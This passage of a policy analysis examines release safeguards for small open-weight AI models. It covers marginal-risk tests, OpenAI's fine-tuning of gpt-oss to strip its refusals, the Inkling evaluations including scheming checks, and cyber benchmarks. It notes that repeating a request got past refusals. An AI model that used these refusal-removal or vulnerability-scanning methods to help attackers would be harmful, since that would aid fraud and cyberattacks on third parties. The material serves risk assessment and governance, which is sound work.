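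Regulators would still need to find out which models had spread widely. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to use other market monitoring instead of the developer's figures for open models. They also propose a system for reporting harmful incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. For open-weight models, reports from large deployers would be more informative, and a regulator could make those mandatory too. Many of these companies are easy to identify. Straight Arrow News reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they run Chinese open-weight models in their products or operations.

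The reply is weak because most of this is voluntary. Maor (2026) warns in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations are adopting open-weight models without addressing the risks. Their number will probably grow. In a Capgemini survey cited by Cybernews, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these models over the next year. Legal duties could close much of this governance gap for businesses.

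Conditions placed on deployers would do little about a person who downloads the laptop model to misuse it, because that person is the deployer. Before publishing the model, the developer still has to test it for any danger that a single user could cause. The start-up can take on the conditions that depend on its customers and its payment system, which the developer could not have known about in January.

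## The case for judging what a release adds to what is already public

Suppose a test shows that the 4-billion-parameter laptop model can write convincing phishing emails. If people can already download a dozen models that do it just as well, withholding this one will stop very few fraudsters, because most will use another. On this view, developers should judge a release by its marginal risk and should be free to release a small model that adds almost none.

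In a hypothetical case, 100 fraudsters would use the laptop model in its first year. If the model were withheld, 95 of them would do the same damage with another model and five would give up, so withholding it would prevent only the harm those five would do. But a clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside company would lose a model it could have run on its own computer.

The clinic could switch to another model too. If the existing models are perfect substitutes, withholding the new one makes equally little difference to honest users and fraudsters. The argument is therefore strongest when a new model is better than existing ones at something useful, such as summarising medical notes, but no better at anything dangerous.

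### Six steps, applied to phishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a six-step framework based on threat modelling in computer security. The framework covers open-weight models of any size and is used on one threat at a time. The last column of the table applies it to the laptop model, with answers that are examples rather than research findings.

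| Step | What the analyst does | The laptop model and targeted phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Names the misuse, the attackers and their resources | A fraudster with an ordinary laptop sends employees personal emails to get their passwords |
| 2. Existing risk | Describes the danger without open models | Fraudsters already write such emails by hand or with hosted chatbots |
| 3. Existing defences | Describes what already limits the harm | Mail filters catch many of these emails, whoever wrote them |
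| 4. Marginal risk | Looks for evidence that open models add to the danger | Testers remove the model's refusals and compare its emails with those from other sources |
| 5. New defences | Asks how easily defenders could respond | Filter makers can train their detectors on the model's output |
| 6. Uncertainty | States the assumptions | Filters keep up, and the model does not open up new groups of victims |

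Given these answers, the marginal risk is probably low. It would be higher if the model wrote fluent emails in a language that other small models handle badly, because fraudsters could reach new victims. The comparison should also include models that run on the same laptop. A much larger open-weight model may write better emails, but a fraudster would have to rent hardware or pay a hosting company to use it.

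The baseline in the second and third steps is a world without open models. Developers who use the test today usually compare a new model with the open-weight models already available, which is a much easier standard to meet. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, but the choice of baseline can determine the result.

In their own examples, the added risk varied by threat. In February 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Their judgement now needs another look. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model,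 had found thousands of unknown flaws and written working attacks without human guidance.

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could fine-tune open image generators to depict a specific person and non-experts could then use the result. Many of these generators ran on a phone or a MacBook, which made it practically impossible to stop them spreading. A small model can therefore still add a lot of risk.

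Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the framework's steps. They considered those studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. Still, missing evidence of marginal risk is a weak reason to assume there is none. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that the framework cannot settle a release decision by itself, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for unforeseen threats.

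### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI assessed what the release would add to what was already public. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

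They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained two specialised versions:

- **Biology.** The model practised searching the web while it reasoned and answered questions from several biology datasets. One dataset contained laboratory procedures into which another AI model had inserted errors for it to find.
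- **Cybersecurity.** The model worked through 264 hacking puzzles with a terminal and a web browser. The team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

The team compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

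On OpenAI's own biology tests, the specialised version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up in a laboratory, but did worse than o3 on the others. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests at least one existing model came close. The main exception was a new test of fixing mistakes in real laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead of other open-weight models even before the harmful training. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the specialised version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

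The cybersecurity training barely helped. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the version with this training scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and that no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and stopping too early.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They had not given the rival models the same harmful training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens their conclusion. However, their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. On some tests, the margin of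 error was also several points, as large as many of the differences between models.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method, but they could not stop the release. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

### The tests of Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists 276 billion, 12 billion of them active. Despite its name, Inkling-Small has about nine times the parameter limit for a small model, and even a compressed copy needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory.

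The company tested the models' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and their ability to apply it. It tested their responses to harmful requests, including when they had tools, and paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI looked for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

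Finally, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyber tests. The fine-tuned versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

Outsiders can check little of this because neither the company's account nor the two model cards give scores for the weapons and cyber tests. Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the first model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

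The cards do include scores for FORTRESS, a safety test that includes adversarial prompts. Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part and Inkling-Small 71.6%, while the other open-weight models on Inkling-Small's card scored from 32% to 86%. A company could therefore call a very wide range of results "in line with other open-weight models". Results from fine-tuned versions matter more for open-weight models, since users can remove refusals.

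### Whether the smaller models got less testing

OpenAI tested its smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, less than its larger one, gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. It is the only one of the four models that counts as small. OpenAI tested both models for refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, false statements and bias, but it ran the harmful fine-tuning only on gpt-oss-120b because that model was more capable.

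OpenAI's decision not to test gpt-oss-20b separately was mostly sound. The smaller model scored 71.5% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b, so it was unlikely to be more dangerous in biology. The gap was much narrower in programming, where the smaller model solved 60.7% of a set of software problems and the larger one solved 62.4%. So if gpt-oss-120b had failed the cyber test, OpenAI would have needed to test gpt-oss-20b as well.

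OpenAI's tests of both models also revealed a weakness in the smaller one. In one test, users tried to make each model break its operator's instructions. The smaller model resisted in 64% of cases, compared with 78% for the larger. A company that connects gpt-oss-20b to its payment system needs to know this, and tests of the larger model alone would not have shown it.

Thinking Machines seems to have tested its two models similarly. The safety sections of the two model cards are almost identical, and the company withheld the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported it would. It is less clear whether the four outside organisations tested both models, because the company says it gave them early access to "Inkling" but reports their findings about the safeguards of both.

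It made sense to test Inkling-Small as much as Inkling, even though it has fewer parameters. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, Inkling-Small scored 40 on a general index of ability, one point below Inkling, and beat Inkling on several coding and reasoning tests.

### Brooks's case against staying behind the frontier

Models that trail others pass a marginal-risk test more easily than models that lead. Ben Brooks objects to this in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers. He points out that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. Meta had meanwhile delayed its largest open model. If every company follows this pattern, anyone who needs the most capable AI will have to rent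 it from a few large firms.

Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and have governments restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce, and only if the evidence met a minimum level of confidence. He expects many of those measures to come from outside the AI industry, including from companies that sell synthetic DNA, banks that can block payments, and social media platforms that moderate content.

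He does accept that governments could, if necessary, require developers of frontier models to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a public institute, and document their decision. This goes further than the July 2026 letter on open weights, which asked governments to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

Brooks's case depends on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim was already debatable when he made it in August 2025, because OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry in July. It has been very hard to defend for cyberattacks since Claude Mythos Preview. It may still be true of many small models, so his argument could be stronger for the laptop model than for the frontier models he wrote about. But for open weights, the confident evidence he asks for would have to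 come before publication.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

The main objection to the marginal-risk test is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog in slowly heating water. Each release adds only a little risk, but it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

In an invented example, a test of help with a dangerous biological task runs from 0 to 100. Experts score 70, and the best open-weight model scores 40. A developer may publish any model that scores at most 3 points higher than the best one already public. If every developer uses the full allowance, the top score after n releases is

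40 + 3n.

The tenth release matches the experts. At five releases a year, that takes two years, and each developer can truthfully say that its model added little.

Something like this happened during OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the specialised version of gpt-oss generally did better. Other companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found were competitive with its specialised version. It was reasonable to count these models because attackers could download them, but their release strengthened the case for publishing gpt-oss without any change to gpt-oss itself. Özcan and colleagues call this a "moving target" and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

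Comparing models only with each other can also hide how capable they all are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test came within five percentage points of its estimate of expert performance. A new model that is no more capable than these may still be close to expert level.

Earlier releases can also help developers build later ones. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. A test limited to whether attackers can do more on release day leaves out what other developers will build with the model.

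Small models rarely score higher than every model already public. They pass the test because larger open-weight models came first. If one of those larger models should never have been public, its release still makes it easier to justify releasing a small model with the same dangerous ability, which then reaches people who have only a laptop.

### Fixed baselines and absolute ceilings

One reply is to fix the baseline. In the invented example, a regulator could limit every model to 10 points above the original score of 40, so the first three releases would pass and the fourth, at 52, would fail. The second and third steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework suggest a similar approach, since they use a world without open models as the baseline, and that baseline does not change when someone publishes another one.

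A fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. If a model that scores 70 on a test is already public, blocking the release of one that scores 52 on the same test protects almost nobody.

Another reply is to add an absolute ceiling on risk. The *International AI Safety Report* says companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they judge marginal risk. With a ceiling of 65 in the example, the eighth release would pass at 64, and the ninth would fail at 67. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* is especially firm about open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. It calls judging each release against the previous one a "slippery slope".

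OpenAI based its decision on both absolute risk and a comparison with other open models. Its advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below "High" even after the harmful training. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually reach a dangerous level. They say even small open models might reach "High" if progress continues at a similar pace.

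*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also combines the two. It bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models well below the frontier need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers and the open-source community. This rule alone would have the same flaw as a moving baseline, because a model with a fixed level of danger falls further below the frontier every year. The framework therefore adds red lines, which suspend a release regardless of how other models perform, and periodic reviews of whether cumulative progress means the threshold should change.

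Tse and colleagues also let the threshold depend on how well society can defend itself. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, could justify a higher threshold for biological knowledge. This is a much better reason to raise the threshold than a rival's release, because screening reduces the harm an attacker can do.

Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Accessibility matters most for a small model, which may help a novice with a laptop a lot even if it adds nothing to what experts with a server can do. The company has not said what result would have stopped the release, but it plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes such conditions.

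Defenders of the marginal-risk test can reply that a ceiling is pointless once someone has exceeded it. If a published model already scores 70, withholding a laptop model that scores 66 may prevent little harm. That is a good argument for one developer deciding alone, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would set the ceiling for all of them. A national regulator could solve this only for developers in its own country.

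The choice between comparing a model with existing ones and setting a fixed ceiling can also depend on the threat. Phishing causes harm through many small crimes, and defenders can adjust their filters between releases, so a comparison is usually enough. With help making a pathogen, a single success could be catastrophic, which justifies a ceiling even if it sometimes blocks a model that adds little. The laptop model's developer could then publish it if it writes phishing emails no better than its rivals, but would have to hold it back if it failed the biological test.

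## How quickly dangerous capabilities reach small models

Small models catch up at different speeds on different tasks. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the best models that fit on one consumer graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in August 2025. Some small models can recognise a serious software flaw when shown the code that contains it. But no published result on a well-known simulated network attack comes from a model known to be small, and there is very little direct measurement of small models' abilities in biology.

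The case for lighter release safeguards on small models depends on how quickly they gain the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. If the lag is six months, a small model could have those capabilities before a regulator has decided what to do about the frontier model.

### Five ways a small model catches up

The most direct route is distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's output, often including its written-out reasoning. In scores collected by Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B got 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Four months later, a version of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on output from its 671-billion-parameter R1 model got 62%.

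A student model mostly learns what its training text covers. If the teacher model's answers are all about mathematics, the student won't pick up the teacher's knowledge of viruses, though it may get better at reasoning about code.

Developers also train small models on more and better data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models get about 20 times as much as is optimal under the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to get the best model from a fixed training budget. A developer who wants a model that is cheap to run has good reason to use far more data than that optimum. The 4-billion-parameter laptop model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 9,000 per parameter.

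Microsoft's Phi models improved quickly without getting much larger. A version with 14 billion parameters scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, and a successor of about the same size scored 57.5% that December. Four months later, a version trained to reason at length scored 69%.

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which lets a bigger model fit on cheaper hardware. At half a byte per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model shrinks from 60 gigabytes to 15 and fits on a gaming graphics card. Quantization adds no ability, and the rounding usually reduces accuracy slightly.

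Reasoning at run time lets a small model use more computation on a hard question, and its user can also ask the same question many times. A model that is right one time in three will be right at least once in five independent attempts 87% of the time. This only helps a user who can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. A user can often test computer code by running it. Checking a laboratory procedure may take a trained biologist weeks, so repetition probably helps small models less in biology than in coding.

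Software around the model can also break a long job into short steps. *PentestChain* (2026) describes a system for testing network defences in which an ordinary program carries out the steps and a 7-billion-parameter model only labels and ranks the options. The paper predicts that a model of that size will trail most on long tasks, and it presents its capability claims as projections until tests are complete.

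Small models have needed help from expert-written software. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) notes that in earlier work, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters did poorly at gaining higher access rights on a Linux computer, even with human guidance. But once an expert has written this software, anyone can copy it.

### What fits on one graphics card

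Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months is the lag between frontier models and those that run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It covers models of up to 40 billion parameters, somewhat above the limit for a small model. Epoch AI based it on GPQA, MMLU (a broad knowledge test), an index from the company Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

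In July 2025, Alibaba published a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, which was one of the best models in the comparison. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, but scored slightly below o1 on the other three measures.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, about the size of the laptop model, shows why one test can mislead. In August 2025 it scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a point above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test, it scored 52% to Claude's 77%. Tuning for GPQA Diamond or a small model's limited room for facts could explain the difference.

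The measured lag is much shorter than the earlier formula implies. If the compute needed for an ability fell threefold each year, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens would trail a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by about 2.4 years. The threefold rate was only illustrative and did not account for distillation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and market forces, so models are not shrinking as quickly as prices are falling.

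Epoch AI's newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, so it is unclear whether the lag for models that run on a single graphics card has changed. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the lag is still six to twelve months, a model that runs on one card will match its general test scores between October 2026 and April 2027.

A lag of 6 to 12 months gives developers time to run a short test on small models after a dangerous capability appears in a frontier model, but it probably doesn't give legislators time to change a law. California reviews the definitions in its AI law once a year, and lawmakers would still have to act on any recommendations from that review.

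### The largest open-weight models

Figures for the open-weight frontier describe much larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Park (2026) in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, which is more than 90 times the limit for a small model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's general index, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

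In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short tasks, some suitable for people with little security experience and others for experts with more than ten years of it. On these tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

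| Models | Compared on | Lag behind the frontier | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best that fit on one consumer card | General tests | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |
| Best open-weight, any size | Epoch AI's general index | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Best open-weight, any size | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Best open-weight, any size | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

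The two cyber figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. None of these sources measures small models on cyber tests, so the table has no row for them. Using AISI's 4 to 7 months for that row would be wrong.

Large open-weight models still matter here because developers can easily distil small models from them. A developer can remove a large model's refusals, generate as much training text as it can afford, and train a small model on that text without any company monitoring the process. AISI's figure is therefore a rough guide to when a capable model to distil from becomes available to everyone. The small model may take longer to catch up, and may never gain all of the large model's capabilities.

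AISI found that running these models is cheap. A simulated attack with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a later joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that open-weight models were still some way behind. The two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of control,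 while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

By October, a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had done something similar with Firefox. Epoch AI reported that it turned security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. This is much harder than spotting a flaw, and it took one of the largest open-weight models.

### AISLE's test of a flaw that Mythos Preview found

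The release of Claude Mythos Preview started an argument about whether smaller models could already do what it did. One of its best-known finds was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, that could give an attacker full control of a machine. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, tested cheaper models on the same flaw.

Its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes a test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the function that contained the flaw, explained where the function's input came from, and asked eight models to look for security problems. Each model had one attempt and no tools. All eight flagged the flaw.

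One of the eight was gpt-oss-20b, a small model that uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B are at the upper edge of the small range. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b are open-weight but too large to count as small. The other two were a lightweight Google model and a Mistral model for code.

The models' results differed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Fort's prompt hinted at what to consider, but only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem. Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Fort gave gpt-oss-20b a C, and Qwen3 32B's answer described the code as "robust". In a third test, on harmless code that looked dangerous, gpt-oss-20b answered correctly and many larger hosted models did not. Fort concludes that skill in cybersecurity is "jagged" and doesn't rise smoothly with model size.

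Fort also asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw. They reasoned about it fluently, but none found Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest part. Some proposed alternatives, which Fort did not test.

Soon after publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version.

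| Model | Small? | Right on flawed code | Right on patched code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Borderline | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | Size not given | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | No | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The only model that was right every time has 120 billion parameters. The model gpt-oss-20b reported a flaw whichever version of the code it was given, so its perfect score on the flawed version is no evidence that it could tell the two apart. The same doubt applies to the original result of eight out of eight.

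False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Across the six models, 12 of the 18 answers on patched code were false alarms. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw, and a scanner catches every flaw but wrongly flags two-thirds of the other functions. Only about one alarm in 667 would be real. Patched functions resemble flawed ones more closely than most code does, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, but someone still has to separate the real alarms from the false ones.

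### From one function to a whole codebase

Critics also objected that Fort had shown the models where to look. Fort replied that a well-designed scanner does this automatically, and later in April he published one. In *System Over Model*, Fort explains that the scanner first has a model write a short security briefing on each file. A second request, with worked examples in the prompt, has the model look for flaws, and several more rounds are meant to weed out false alarms.

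Fort ran the scanner on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD in ten hours. Hundreds of findings remained after filtering. He reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and some were real, unfixed flaws. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. This scan, another of OpenBSD and all the comparisons between models cost less than $100 in total.

However, the full scan used gpt-5.4-nano, a hosted OpenAI model of undisclosed size. Fort tested the open-weight models only on individual files that he knew contained a flaw. On the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-20b found it in two of three runs and raised no false alarm about it on the patched version. Qwen3 32B found it in one of three runs. The scanner reliably found only a handful of AISLE's 15 earlier discoveries in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

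A security researcher then ran Fort's scanner with models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reports that gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B each scanned about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw, and neither flagged it in the end. Gemma hallucinated a safety check, while gpt-oss-20b found the flaw but voted it down in later rounds.

The results changed with repeated attempts. Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the flawed file, including five by a copy quantized to four bits per parameter, although five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. With gpt-oss-20b, the finding survived the later rounds in 11 of 14 tries. These attempts were all repeats on one file, not new scans of all 50.

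False alarms were a bigger problem than misses. Gemma's full run ended with 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect, unrelated to the famous flaw. clearbluejar added a step in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each problem, which cut the list to five. In a separate test on the famous flaw, this step kept it in all five runs. clearbluejar teaches a course on such methods, but published the code and results for others to check.

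Another test conflicted with Fort's results. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, gave open-weight and frontier models tools and the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. None of the models found either flaw, and most still failed when told which function to examine. The difference may come from Fort's prompts, which include examples of common memory errors. If so, Fort's results depended partly on the prompts, but an attacker can copy those too, because AISLE published the scanner.

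AISLE has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the expertise around the model, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells competing tools, and Anthropic benefits if Mythos Preview looks unique. However, Fort published his transcripts, the failures on patched code and a clear list of limits. One limit was that he had not shown any open model finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

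His results support the narrower claim that a small model can recognise this one flaw when given the right file. There was no lag for that task, because OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview went further by finding the flaw without such help and turning it into a working attack. A regulator who asks when the capability will reach small models needs to say which of these tasks it means.

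### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

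By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In July, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Then Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model reported to finish, about three months after Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI recorded one success in ten attempts for Kimi K3 and an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%.

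None of these results is for a model known to be small. Small models would probably do badly, because errors add up over a long task. If the steps were independent, a model that gets 90% of them right would finish all 32 only 3% of the time. To finish 60% of the time, it would need to get about 98.4% of them right. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but the calculation shows why a model can be good at single tasks and still fail at the whole attack. A small gain in reliability on each step could also sharply raise the completion rate, so repeated failures shouldn't reassure a regulator much.

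When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in Import AI (2026) that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. His company sells closed models, and AISI treats the comparison on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. If Clark is right, small distilled models may have the same weakness, and short benchmarks would overstate how dangerous they are.

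The simulation is also easier than a real attack in some ways. It contains deliberate weaknesses, no defenders respond, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Finishing it shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it access.

### Biology and models trained on sequences

None of these lags can be applied directly to biology. AISI says its cyber results can't be used to infer anything about other abilities, and a small model's limited capacity to store facts may matter more in biology than in programming. Web search can supply some of the missing facts.

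The UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and solving problems in experiments. According to The Next Web, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, which is far too large to count as a small model, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

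It is much less clear whether small general models score near experts on tests of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI left gpt-oss-20b out of its harmful biology training, and the model's score on graduate-level science questions doesn't show whether it can guide someone through dangerous laboratory work. RAND has also tracked small models' benchmark scores (see the next section). If the lag for models that run on one graphics card also applied to dangerous knowledge, small models would reach the frontier's current level within about a year, but no test cited here has confirmed that.

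Specialised biological models need separate treatment because they don't have to follow a frontier model at all. They train on sequences of DNA or of the building blocks of proteins instead of ordinary text. By learning which sequences occur in nature, such a model can help scientists predict a protein's structure, estimate the effect of a mutation or propose a new protein. It doesn't need to write essays or know history, so it can be very good at its one task with little compute. A model with a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would take

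6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which is less than a hundredth of the laptop model's total. Even xTrimoPGLM, the biological model that Hooker used as a test case, took less compute than the laptop model (about 6 × 10²³ FLOP), although it has about 100 billion parameters and is not small.

The danger of a specialised model depends on what the user can do with its output. Someone still has to judge whether a predicted sequence is useful, produce it and test it. For now, these tools probably help trained scientists much more than novices. A general model that can explain the tool and suggest what to try next could narrow that gap, and both models might run on the same laptop.

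## What harm small models have done and could do

Small models have already done serious harm, most clearly by generating fake sexual images of real people. They could also cheaply write the text for large frauds and propaganda campaigns. But no small model is publicly known to have helped cause a mass-casualty attack or comparable disaster.

People who favor lighter safeguards for small models and people who favor equal safeguards partly disagree about which kind of harm to plan for. Frequent harm consists of many separate incidents, each with one or a few victims, such as a fraud or a fake nude. An incident can devastate its victim, but defenders can learn from it before the next one. Catastrophic harm comes from a single event that kills many people or causes enormous damage, such as the release of a pathogen. These events are too rare for anyone to estimate their likelihood from past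 cases.

### Sexual images made with small models

The clearest record of harm comes from image generators, some of which are much smaller than the 4-billion-parameter laptop model. DeepNude, published in 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. According to *Small models, big threats*, a January 2026 paper by Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND, DeepNude used a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight image model. People downloaded DeepNude more than 95,000 times in the first week. Copies appeared on other sites after the original page closed, and clones are still in use.

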